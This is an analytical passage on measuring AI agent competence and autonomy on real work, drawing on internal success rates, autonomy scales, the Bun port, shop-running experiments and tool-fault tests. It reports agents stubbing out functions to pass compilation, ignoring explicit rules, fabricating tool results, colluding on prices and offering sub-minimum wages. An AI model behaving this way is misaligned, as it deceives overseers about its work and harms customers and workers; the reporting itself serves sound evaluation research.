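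Success varies widely by type of work. OpenAI highlights three specific tasks. TechRadar gives success rates for three broader categories from August to October. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, adds two other specific tasks.

| Kind of work at OpenAI | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
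| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication (broad category) | 69% |
| Analysis (broad category) | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure (broad category) | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

OpenAI has working agents for four of these eight kinds of work if a working agent must succeed at least half the time, and for none if it must succeed 80% of the time. Monitoring comes within a percentage point of the 80% threshold.

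Whether a program can check the result doesn't by itself predict which real tasks an agent can do. Agents are supposed to be best at work that can be checked this way, such as code for inference and serving (the systems that run a finished model for its users), yet that code comes last in the table and communication is near the top. One likely reason is that the standard of success differs. A researcher may be content with an adequate summary of an experiment, while new serving code has to work inside a large body of existing software. The tasks may also differ in length.

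OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily despite these rates. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth a day in October, 62% more than in September. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports that researchers use an average of 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays each per day, 11 times as much as in May. In one survey, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career human engineer and a 2024 model. To keep their agents for three months, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. An agent that fails more than half of its longer tasks can evidently still be valuable. Whether it is worth using depends partly on how much work it takes to check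 its output, which a success rate doesn't measure.

OpenAI also warns that part of the rise since March may come from changes in what researchers choose to delegate. This effect could be large. For example, an agent that succeeds on 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of inference-code tasks, and gets no other work, would have an overall success rate of 30% if monitoring made up 10% of its tasks in March. If that share grew to 40% by October, the overall rate would rise to 47% without any improvement in the agent.

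### Nine minutes at Google, sixteen at OpenAI

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compares these internal figures with the commonly quoted time horizons. OpenAI's data, after some adjustments, give an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. Google published a similar chart, covering a single period, when it released Gemini Argon, and Naam reads an 80% horizon of about 9 minutes from it.

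He compares these with estimates derived from benchmarks. Among the models METR has measured, the 80% horizon doubles with about every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude Mythos Preview has an 80% horizon of 4 hours on METR's chart, so a model that scores five points higher should reach about 8 hours. This method gives a horizon of nearly 9 hours for OpenAI's models, 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's data, and about 6 hours for Google's models, 41 times as long as the one in Google's data. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario published in 2025, noted that there could be a significant gap between benchmark tasks and real ones, but it still overestimated the real figures by more than 100 times.

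A gap of 33 times is about five doublings. If horizons on real work doubled every 3.6 months, as they reportedly do on benchmarks, real work would lag benchmarks by about a year and a half. More seriously, Naam claims that the gap is growing. He points to the 80% horizon in OpenAI's data, which grew far more slowly from June to October than the METR trend predicts. If he is right, we can't use a benchmark trend to estimate when agents will reach the floor for real work, even with a fixed delay added.

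The choice of 80% has a lot to do with this result, as a rough calculation from OpenAI's four headline figures shows. Treat a two-to-four-hour task as 170 minutes long and a four-to-eight-hour task as 340 minutes, the geometric middles of the two ranges. Then draw METR's kind of curve, with slope $\beta$, through the two success rates. For October this gives

$$\beta = \ln\frac{0.46}{0.54} - \ln\frac{0.35}{0.65} \approx 0.46$$

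$$h_{0.8} = 170 \cdot 2^{-\left(\ln 4 - \ln\frac{0.46}{0.54}\right)/\beta} \approx 16 \text{ minutes}$$

The same steps give the other values.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min | 19 months |

The agreement with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, since he had to raise OpenAI's reported number to reach it. But the table shows that the same data can be read as either slow or fast progress. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than on benchmarks, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. Agents improved most on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve, so extending it back to short tasks shows little gain there. As with METR's own 80% horizons, the result depends heavily on the shape of the curve, which here is extended far below the two-hour tasks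 it is based on.

The gap is also smaller at a 50% success rate. Naam cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, that the most powerful available models can complete tasks 30 to 40 hours long. If that estimate is for a 50% success rate, as such estimates usually are, it is 14 to 18 times the 2 hours 13 minutes in OpenAI's data.

Naam's adjustments add more uncertainty. He raised OpenAI's figure because researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible tasks and because the agents' tools sometimes fail. If 10% of the delegated tasks were impossible, no agent could succeed more than 90% of the time, and refitting the curve to the remaining tasks would move the 80% horizon from 16 minutes to 26. Naam finds that this uncertainty hardly changes his conclusions, which is fair given the 33-fold gap, but the 16 minutes is an estimate and should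 not be quoted as a measurement.

Whether to remove the ambiguous tasks is also debatable. Removing impossible tasks makes sense because they don't measure an agent's competence. But working out what somebody wants is a large part of real work, so a test that drops every unclear task becomes more like the tidy benchmarks it was meant to replace.

METR measures tasks by how long they take a newcomer, while OpenAI's estimates probably describe its own researchers, who already know the code. According to Naam, an expert in the field may be up to ten times faster than a newcomer. A task that OpenAI counts as 16 minutes could then be up to 160 minutes on METR's scale, and the gap would shrink from 33 times to about 3. At 3.6 months per doubling, that is half a year of progress instead of a year and a half. Naam acknowledges the difference and points out that his gaps are much larger than tenfold.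 Still, he compares the two kinds of hours directly, so his 33-fold gap reflects both the agents' weakness on messy work and the speed of OpenAI's staff.

Finally, agents only get the tasks that researchers choose to give them. Researchers may keep the work they expect agents to fail at, which makes agents look better than they are. But a researcher who can run several agents at once may give them tasks that are unlikely to succeed but take little effort to try, which makes agents look worse. By October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran at least four agents at once. People who delegate 11 times as much as they did in May are almost certainly handing over tasks they used to keep. If those tasks are harder, the success rate understates how much the agents improved, which could explain some of the slow growth Naam found from June to October. OpenAI warned of the opposite error,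 so the shift in tasks could have biased the trend in either direction.

Even with the full tenfold correction, agents do worse on real tasks than benchmarks predict, so Naam's central point still holds. The benchmark-based figures are also extrapolations beyond the range that METR considers reliable. His claim that the gap is growing is much less certain, because it depends on four months of data, the 80% horizon and a changing set of tasks.

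### Research questions without an answer key

Internal records show how agents do on the tasks people already trust them with. To test them on more open-ended work, researchers have to set such tasks and ask people to judge the results. Kinniment and colleagues included several such tasks in METR's November 2026 update, which covers publicly available models. They chose tasks that require judgement and matter for automating AI research. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments.

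Newsroom America, relaying an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. This suggests a serious weakness, but experienced people's proposals may often be judged not useful too. Measuring how far agents fall short would require knowing how many designs the staff scored and how many human designs would have passed the same judgement. The philosophical arguments allow a clearer comparison, because people did the same task and the models did worse.

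Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted in the same article, welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. He and Arvind Narayanan, who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology together, had worked on a more demanding test, which Peter Kirgis and colleagues published in July 2026. The newsletter's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes the test. The team asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers to write down their main research questions. Agents then had six days, thousands of dollars of credits for calling AI models, and computing power to answer the same questions and write their own papers. The original researchers reviewed the results. The team calls this a "shadow evaluation" because the agent shadows a study that people have already carried out.

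The results had not been published, so no agent could have trained on them or found them online. The reviewers had spent months on the same question, which helped them judge the agents' work. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and a second run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions went similarly.

Both authors unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. The team spent more than 100 hours reading the agents' logs to find out what had gone wrong. The agents handled the engineering without help. They also proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, but soon dropped them based on low-quality or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious targets within the first day and never fundamentally changed course. Their AI review tools flagged many of the problems that the human reviewers later raised, but the agents responded by adding caveats to their existing findings. They also ignored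 explicit rules on how long to explore and how long the paper could be. Both agents stopped with hours left and more than half of their credits unspent, although their instructions encouraged them to use the whole budget.

Two rejections are weak evidence of an agent's success rate. An agent that produces an acceptable paper half the time would still fail twice in a row a quarter of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 10%, the team would need 29 rejections in a row, which would require 29 unpublished questions whose authors were willing to review the answers. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The account of how the agents failed is better evidence than the number of rejections, because ignoring a length limit or leaving half the budget unspent is a failure regardless of the reviewer's taste.

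OpenAI researchers describe a similar weakness, saying that agents lack "research taste" and produce low-quality work that people must review closely, according to Infobae. They credited people with all the main ideas they named behind GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the same day as the November report, some researchers working on pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) said they had developed ideas together with OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and one credited it with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in generating ideas for long. The interview samples are small and come from a company that sells agents, but they suggest that the least competence an agent needs for open-ended research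 is not far above that of the best models of late 2026.

### Why real work gives no fixed floor

A test based on real work needs people to judge it, which quickly becomes expensive. Lee calculates that METR, which pays its testers at least $50 an hour, would spend at least $8,000 to have one person complete a single 160-hour task. With METR's usual four testers, the task would cost at least $32,000 before any agent had tried it. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers would agree, since some would have to leave their jobs for weeks. Open-ended work is harder to test than timing people on a task, because somebody must also decide whether each result is good, and Lee points out that we struggle to judge human workers in the same situations.

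Paid freelance work seems to avoid this problem, because a client either accepts a job or refuses it, and payment may be a good sign that the job succeeded. But a job's price can't replace hours as the scale for stating the least competence an agent needs, because price had no relation to success in OpenAI's test on freelance jobs.

Another approach is to measure whether a whole organisation gets more done with agents, instead of testing them on individual tasks. Naam cites a METR investigation which found that Anthropic's internal index of model capabilities rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. METR judged that AI-assisted research probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, but the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Outsiders can't easily settle the question, because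 Anthropic made METR redact what Naam calls the most compelling evidence. Even an undisputed speedup would reveal little about the least competence an agent needs, because a company can speed up by using excellent agents a little or mediocre agents a lot.

The internal records have another limitation, which matters more for setting a compute cap than for a company deciding what to buy. Finding the least competence an agent needs means testing weak models, but OpenAI's researchers naturally use the newest ones they have. Their records may show when agents began to succeed at some kind of work, but not whether an older, weaker model could have done it with a better scaffold. To find out, OpenAI would have to save a sample of its tasks, restore the files and tools as they were, and run a series of weaker models on those tasks.

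Saving a sample of tasks would also stop the mix from shifting. But as agents take over some work, people turn to other work, and a sample from 2026 will gradually stop representing what they want done. The sample may also leak into training data. A shadow evaluation loses its main advantage once the original authors publish, because later models may have read the answer. That makes it hard to compare models released a year apart on the same question. So a regulator has to choose between a live record, where the tasks change along with the agents, and a fixed sample, which becomes another benchmark.

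Neither option would give a floor for "real work" in general. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, and the figures in the table of OpenAI's tasks range from 25% to 79% within one research organisation. OpenAI's 46% reflects the tasks its researchers chose in October 2026. A law firm couldn't use it to predict how agents would do on its contracts, and OpenAI couldn't use it to predict results if its researchers began to delegate different work. Anyone setting such a floor has to name the job, the mix of tasks within it and the person who decides what counts as success.

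Records of real work are more useful for correcting a minimum competence stated in benchmark hours. Suppose a regulator wants to know when agents can do an hour's worth of AI research work 80% of the time. If the work would take an hour for an OpenAI researcher who knows the code, the matching benchmark horizon is about 33 hours by Naam's ratio. If it would take a newcomer an hour, and newcomers take ten times as long, the horizon is only about 3 hours.

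## Working without supervision as the test

In OpenAI's first published figures on its own research, more than half of the longer tasks its agents completed had needed a person to step in. A test of real work can count those tasks as successes because the researchers got what they wanted, even though someone had to be on hand. If the woman with the dental appointment has to approve every message her agent sends, and correct it when it offers a day she is away, she saves some typing but still spends her lunch break on the appointment.

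One could therefore draw the line between a tool and an agent at the point where nobody has to approve the system's steps or rescue it. The economic reason is that human attention limits how much work a supervised system can take over. If every hour of an agent's work needs ten minutes of a person's time, one person can keep at most six agents busy, however cheap the agents become. The line also matters for safety, because once a system no longer needs people to rescue it, it doesn't halt when they walk away, but keeps going until somebody stops it.

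### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its design lets it act without the user's involvement. It grades autonomy by the role left to the user, using the example of an agent writing a report on the use of generative AI in the United States.

| Level | User's role | How the report gets written |
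|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises pages on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | User and agent divide the work between them, and the user can take over the agent's share at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work and asks for preferences and advice, which the user gives in comments |
| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only when something blocks it, such as a login page, or to confirm an important step |
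| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers the finished report, and the user can only read a log or press an emergency off-switch |

The agent in the example has the same model, tools and surroundings at all five levels. Only the design changes, so Feng and colleagues call autonomy a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action, and can let a much weaker one run alone on simple, well-defined tasks. An agent that does sums all day without supervision is highly autonomous, even if its only tool is a calculator.

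The "user" in this scheme can be another AI agent, so an agent at level 1 might take all its instructions from a second agent, with no human involved. A test for unsupervised operation therefore has to treat all the cooperating agents as a single system and count only what people do.

Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from a European think tank, also has five levels but uses them to decide who is liable when an agent does harm. It borrows the idea from Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which shields the person in the car from criminal liability for the way the vehicle drives itself. At levels 1 and 2, liability would stay largely with the user. At levels 3 and 4 it would begin to shift to developers, who would bear more of it at level 5. Users would keep some liability even at level 5, since people who could never be liable might deploy agents carelessly.

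Interface's levels depend on the breadth of the agent's functions, its access to the outside world, and who decides when and how it acts. The background calculator would reach level 5 on the scale of Feng and colleagues because nobody is involved, but it would rank low on Interface's scale because it does one narrow thing in a closed system. Interface's scale makes sense for liability, where the possible harm matters. The scale of Feng and colleagues suits a test of unsupervised operation better because it doesn't mix up how much a system may do with how much help it gets.

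Interface also warns that training compute and capability may not be enough to classify agents, because risk depends on how people deploy them. This is a fair point about finished products, but a compute cap applies before anyone has decided how to deploy the model, and whoever gets hold of the model later can change the level.

British law also requires a vehicle to be authorised before it may drive itself on public roads, so somebody has to be satisfied that it drives well enough. Interface notes that no comparable regime exists for agents. An agent's level therefore shows how much freedom people have given it, not whether it can do the job.

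### Permission and competence

In 2025, the Wall Street Journal let two AI agents run a vending kiosk in its newsroom, one as shopkeeper and one as chief executive. According to Futurism, they started with $1,000 and ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and the business was ruined. Although the reporters tried hard to get things for free, which ordinary customers do less often, the agents had plenty of freedom and used it poorly.

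To pass the test, an agent must reach a result without anyone approving a step or intervening, and the person who set the task must accept that result. Running alone is not enough, because anyone could give a far weaker model the same freedom by switching off its approval step. If it were enough, a model that repeats the same failed command all night would pass, and the competence floor would be close to zero.

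Feng and colleagues describe a procedure, called an assisted evaluation, that supplies such a clause. The evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If the agent reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as level 5. If it falls short, the evaluator runs it again with a user who may approve or reject actions, as at level 4, then with one who also gives advice, and so on until the agent passes. The agent's level reflects the least help it needed to reach that success rate.

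This level is a different quantity from the one that a developer chooses. The chosen level says how much freedom the agent has, and the measured one says how much freedom it can use well. Only the measured level depends on competence, and it fits into the definition of the floor with one more variable. With $L$ for the user's level of involvement, from 1 (operator) to 5 (observer),

$$F(T, r, L) = \min \{\, m : \text{for some available scaffold } s,\ (m, s) \text{ passes } T \text{ at rate } r \text{ with the user at level } L \,\}$$

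At level 1 the floor almost vanishes, because a skilled user who does the planning and the difficult parts will finish the job with nearly any model. It normally rises with $L$, since an agent that can finish without help can usually finish with it. (Feng and colleagues allow for exceptions, such as material so complex that a user's involvement introduces errors.)

The step from level 4 to level 5 may be very small. Feng and colleagues criticise company safety frameworks that set thresholds by whether an agent can do something, such as earn money, entirely alone. An agent that fails alone but succeeds once a user clicks "approve" is about as risky as one that needs no click, because a few lines of code can click "approve" every time. Since the floor allows any available scaffold, an agent that lacks only approvals already passes at level 5. Approvals raise the floor only when the person giving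 them contributes something, such as noticing that the agent is about to delete the wrong file.

The procedure also needs many tasks. If the evaluator used a single task on which an agent has an even chance of success with or without help, the agent would, by luck, be rated level 5 half the time and level 4 a quarter of the time.

### Three ways to count human help

An evaluator could count human interventions per task, session or other unit of work. Companies can get this number from ordinary logs, and it reflects gradual improvement. But interventions also fall when users stop paying attention, so the count means little without a success rate. People also intervene for different reasons. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sorted a sample of 500,000 occasions on which people interrupted its coding agent, Claude Code. In 32% of cases they supplied missing technical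 context or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 19% they already had enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Interruptions of this last kind are weak evidence about the agent's competence.

Another candidate is the longest run that ends in an accepted result. It is easy to understand and hard to fake, but it records only the best case, which improves with the number of attempts. An agent with a one-in-a-thousand chance of finishing an enormous task has a 63% chance of finishing it at least once in a thousand attempts. The length of the run should also be measured in hours of skilled human work, as in METR's time horizons, and not in clock time.

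The third measure is the share of tasks that the agent finishes acceptably with no intervention. If one agent needs one intervention on each of ten tasks, and another needs ten on one task and none on the other nine, both average one intervention per task. But the first finishes no tasks alone, and the second finishes 90% of them alone. Somebody has to watch the first agent all day, while the second could take over most of the work if its user can tell which task will go wrong.

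The share is the best of the three for setting a floor because it is a success rate over a stated population of tasks, so it can serve directly as $r$. But it counts every question the agent asks as a failure. Claude Code stops most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of its stops in Anthropic's sample), and sometimes because it lacks a password or other access (12%). An agent that guessed instead of asking would look more independent, but some of its guesses would be wrong in ways the user notices only later. An evaluator can reduce the problem by giving the agent its passwords and telling it the user's full preferences beforehand, though the tasks then become tidier than real work.

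### How people supervise a coding agent

Anthropic's study is the largest look at what people do in practice. It measured how long Claude Code works in each turn, from when it starts until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. It then fell somewhat, while the number of users doubled.

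Because the rise was smooth across model releases, Anthropic infers that models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. The inference is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. The figures are seven-day averages, and users may take weeks to learn what a new model can do, so a real jump in capability could also look smooth. Turn length also doesn't measure outcomes, so a 45-minute turn counts the same whether it produced working software or errors that took an afternoon to fix.

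Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Because these figures include outcomes, they are better evidence that the agents needed less help, although Claude itself judged which sessions succeeded and how hard they were.

People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran on full auto-approve, which lets the agent act without asking. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each step in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Part of the change may come from the product, which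 asks for approval by default, and part from experienced users attempting harder tasks.

On this evidence, a session on auto-approve is often supervised. Each new turn also begins with a message from the user, so a ten-turn task has had ten human inputs even if nobody interrupted it. Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require a human to approve every action, and should instead ask whether people can monitor and intervene. For the same reason, approval settings would be a poor test of whether a system is a tool or an agent.

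In a separate sample of about a million actions by agents that Anthropic's business customers had built, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. Anthropic treats this as an upper bound because its classifier sometimes found human involvement where there was none. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for highly complex ones, perhaps because checking each step becomes impractical when there are many.

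### The Bun port

A striking recent case of long-running agent work had a supervisor throughout. Bun is a widely used program for running and building JavaScript software. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rules out many of the memory errors that had troubled Bun. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents running mostly on a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 translated 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days in May 2026. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and the tokens would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

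The work satisfies the outcome clause about as well as one could hope. Sumner merged the new code only after Bun's entire test suite, with more than a million checks, passed on every platform, and he confirmed that no tests had been skipped. He later counted 19 regressions (things that used to work and no longer did), all since fixed. Claude Code has run on the Rust version since June. Willison (2026), a programmer, found a version number in his own copy of Claude Code that supports this.

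The clause on supervision fails, because Sumner monitored the work for most of the 11 days. Before any code existed, he spent three hours working out translation rules with Claude. He then read over the guides and tried the process on three files before running it on all 1,448. Two minutes into the full run, the agents began to disrupt one another's work through Git, the system that tracks changes to the code, and he had to forbid most Git commands. Later, when the goal was to get the code to compile, some agents replaced troublesome functions with empty placeholders. He added a rule telling the reviewing agents to reject such workarounds, and the problem stopped within hours.

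The agents worked at roughly level 3 on the scale of Feng and colleagues, since Sumner gave direction and seldom took over the work himself. We can't tell how long their longest unsupervised run was, because he doesn't say how long they went without a correction. The port was a single task and they didn't finish it alone, so their share of tasks finished alone is zero. They still saved a lot of human effort. Even if Sumner had worked 12 hours on each of the 11 days, he would have put in 132 hours, about 2% of the roughly 6,000 in his estimate. An agent may therefore be very useful long before it can work without supervision.

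The port was also unusually easy to supervise. Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, so they worked unchanged on the new code, and the agents could run them at every stage to see what was still broken. Much of the job split into separate files that many agents could translate at once. Under METR's rule that a task must be one coherent piece of work, a good part of the port was many short tasks, so it does not show a 6,000-hour time horizon.

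### Shops run by agents

Running a business is harder to divide up, because a bad order in March leaves less money in April. Vending-Bench, a test by Andon Labs, puts an agent in charge of a simulated vending-machine business. Epoch AI describes the second version, in which the agent runs the business alone for a simulated year and has to deal with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. A run takes about 2,000 turns, compared with 175 or fewer in the other tests listed, according to a slide by Andon Labs co-founder Petersson (2026). The score is the money left at the end, averaged over five runs.

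Since no human helps in any run, the score depends only on the outcome, and Andon Labs can put weak and strong models through the same simulated year. Records of real use don't provide that comparison. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, August 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, apparently in a version where three models competed.

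The average doesn't show how reliable the agent was. Five runs that each ended near $11,182 would give the same average as one run that ended with $55,910 and four that ended with nothing. Setting a minimum level of competence requires a pass mark, such as "ends the year in profit in four runs out of five", and a count of the runs that succeed. The models also began to coordinate their prices by email, so a real owner might not accept even a large profit.

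Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) had an agent called Claudius run a real shop, a small one in the company's San Francisco office. Claudius lost money in the first phase. In the second, reported in December 2025, it had newer models, better tools and branches in New York and London, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic credits much of the gain to making Claudius follow procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before quoting them. But Anthropic changed the model and the scaffold together, and the staff grew tired of haggling, so the result can't show how much competence the job requires.

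Claudius also worked under supervision. It had no access to a payment interface, so it had to check with a human before every purchase, and Anthropic concluded that the agents "still needed a great deal of human support". People carried the goods and stacked the shelves, which has nothing to do with the model's competence. But they also stepped in when Claudius offered a member of staff a security job at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, and when it accepted a prank vote and announced that an employee was now chief executive.

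Anthropic had tried to replace some of this human oversight with a second agent, Seymour Cash, that managed Claudius. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and handed out more refunds and store credit instead. It ran on the same model as Claudius, and Anthropic says it shared many of the same blind spots. In the Bun port, agents that checked other agents' code caught many real errors. They had clear instructions to look for faults, and a test suite to catch what they missed.

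### What people leave alone and what they report

Like OpenAI's researchers, the users in all these cases chose what to leave to an agent. A programmer who lets Claude Code run for 45 minutes has usually picked a task that she expects to go well, or one where a failure would do little harm, so the length of the run reflects her judgement as well as the agent's ability. Anthropic's experienced users may also be a selected group, because those whose agents kept failing had less reason to reach their 750th session. Some of the growth in trust could therefore come from sceptics leaving.

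Reports of single projects are also biased towards success, because people write about the projects that worked. Suppose an agent could carry out a port like Bun's in one attempt out of twenty. If a hundred companies tried, about five would have a success to announce, and most of the other 95 would go back to their old code without publishing anything. Sumner planned to spend a week on a test that he expected to fail, and if it had failed, we might never have heard about it. He also works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and sells the model he used. He discloses this, and his account of the false starts is unusually full, but it is still one attempt by someone who knew the code better than almost anybody. The Project Vend report has the opposite emphasis, since Anthropic described its AI shopkeeper's mistakes at length.

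An evaluator could remove both biases by using a saved sample of real tasks, which measuring the floor requires anyway. The evaluator would have to draw the tasks at random before anyone knew how the agents would do, have a person standing by, and count every run, including those a user would have abandoned after an hour. This is affordable for tasks that take people hours or days, but not for projects the size of the Bun port, at least at 2026 prices. Twenty attempts at $165,000 each would cost $3.3 million for a single model, before paying the people standing by.

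## Recovery from new obstacles as the test

On one view of agency, an agent works only if it can cope with obstacles that nobody prepared it for. An agent that can't may still look independent until something unexpected happens. Suppose the dental practice replaces its booking website overnight, so that the scaffold's directions no longer work and the free slots are behind a new login page. If the agent finds the slots on the new site and books one, the woman never learns that anything changed, but if it keeps repeating the old steps, she has to make the booking herself.

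Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig take a version of this view in their standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, where they hold that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of its own observations. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) reviews 21 papers and reports that many authors rely on this definition. It is much stricter than the definition of Feng and colleagues, under which a script that pays the same bill every month unsupervised is highly autonomous. Under Russell and Norvig's definition, the script has almost no autonomy, because its programmer decided every step in advance.

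Taken literally, Russell and Norvig's definition would disqualify every language model, since nearly everything a model knows comes from training that its developers chose. People also start with prior knowledge, such as a sense of objects and space. An agent should be judged by how efficiently it gets from what it already knows to what it needs to know. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed defining intelligence this way, as efficiency in acquiring new skills. By this measure, a chess program that needs millions of practice games to play well would rank below a person who plays decently after fifty.

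Recovery also matters for safety, because a safeguard is another obstacle to an agent pursuing a goal. A 2023 proposal on "autonomous replication and adaptation" therefore made the ability to adapt part of a danger threshold.

### Own mistakes, broken tools and unfamiliar places

People use "recovery" for at least three abilities. In one, the agent corrects its own mistake. For example, it books Tuesday although the woman is away that day, then sees the clash in her calendar and moves the appointment. It already had the evidence and knew how to use every tool, so it only had to check its work and give up an earlier choice. The agents in the shadow evaluation of AI research were poor at this and answered criticism with caveats.

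If the calendar server is down, the agent has done nothing wrong, but it has to notice the failure and find a way around it. It could try again later, email the practice or tell the woman that it can't finish. If the practice has redesigned its website, the tools still work, but the agent has to learn new steps. The hardest case is an environment where the agent doesn't know what its actions do or what would count as success.

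An agent may be good at one of these and bad at another. Reflecting on its own errors helps an agent only if it has accurate information to reflect on. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) cites ReliabilityBench, a test in which an agent designed to reflect in this way held up worse than a simpler one when tool faults were combined with other disturbances.

### Breaking the tools on purpose

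Researchers measure how agents cope with broken tools through fault injection, in which a layer of software between the agent and its tools makes chosen calls fail. *AgentCheck* (2026) describes a method in which the agent first runs with its real tools, then runs again with every tool response held constant except one, which the software corrupts. Over several repeats, a difference between the two kinds of run should come from that fault.

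*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo and Owotogbe, 2026) reports a large experiment of this kind on tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to software. The experiment combined two sizes of OpenAI's open gpt-oss model (20 and 120 billion parameters) with three scaffolds and three fault conditions. It had 1,350 cells, or 75 per combination if they were evenly divided. Some faults were permanent, some were temporary and some were intermittent.

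The average task-completion score fell from 8.08 out of 10 without faults to 3.23 with them, so the agents kept about 40% of their score. The larger model did not keep a larger share than the smaller one (p = 0.96). It completed 91.1% of its runs under faults, if anything a lower rate than the smaller model's. The high completion rate and low average score suggest that the agents usually produced a result, but often a poor one.

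These results don't rule out that competence helps. Both models are far weaker than the best of 2026, and a high p-value means only that the experiment didn't detect a difference. Even if two models keep the same share of their scores, the better one may pass a test that the weaker one fails. For example, if models that score 9 and 7 without faults both keep 40% with faults, they score 3.6 and 2.8, and only the first reaches a pass mark of 3. Permanent faults also make some tasks impossible. If the only calendar tool never works again, no agent can book anything, so the test should count an honest report of failure as a success.

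Agents don't always report failures honestly. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, agents sometimes invented results even though they had received the tool's error message. Silent failures are worse because they produce no error message. If the calendar tool returns only the first ten of 25 appointments without a warning, the agent will wrongly think the woman is free at three o'clock. The proposed remedy is a monitor in the scaffold that checks what the tools returned before the agent decides how to recover. A better scaffold may therefore improve this kind of recovery more than a moderately better model would. With a good enough monitor, the minimum competence needed to cope with broken tools could be fairly low.

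### Games without instructions

The best-known test of whether an agent can work out an unfamiliar environment is ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small video games released in March 2026 by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes the design. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, depending on the game. Nobody tells the player what these actions do or how to win. The grid changes only when the player acts, so reaction speed doesn't matter. An easy first level teaches the basics, and later levels combine several rules.

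The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so that players could rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. They also checked that the games differed from one another. If a single program that solved two games was at most half the combined length of two separate solutions, the games were probably too similar.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize considered only games that at least two of them finished. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least someone can solve each game, not that a typical person can solve them all.

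The score rewards efficiency as well as success. For each completed level, it is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

where $h$ is the number of actions that the median player needed, among those who finished the level, and $a$ is the number that the agent needed. A cap slightly above the human level keeps one lucky shortcut from dominating the average. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the human scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many would score 1%. Unfinished levels score zero, and later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the total, so an agent that only ever finished first levels, at human speed, would score 6.7%.

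At launch, no leading model came close to that, but this changed quickly. The scores since then were all measured on the standard harness (ARC Prize's word for its scaffold).

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (at launch) | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
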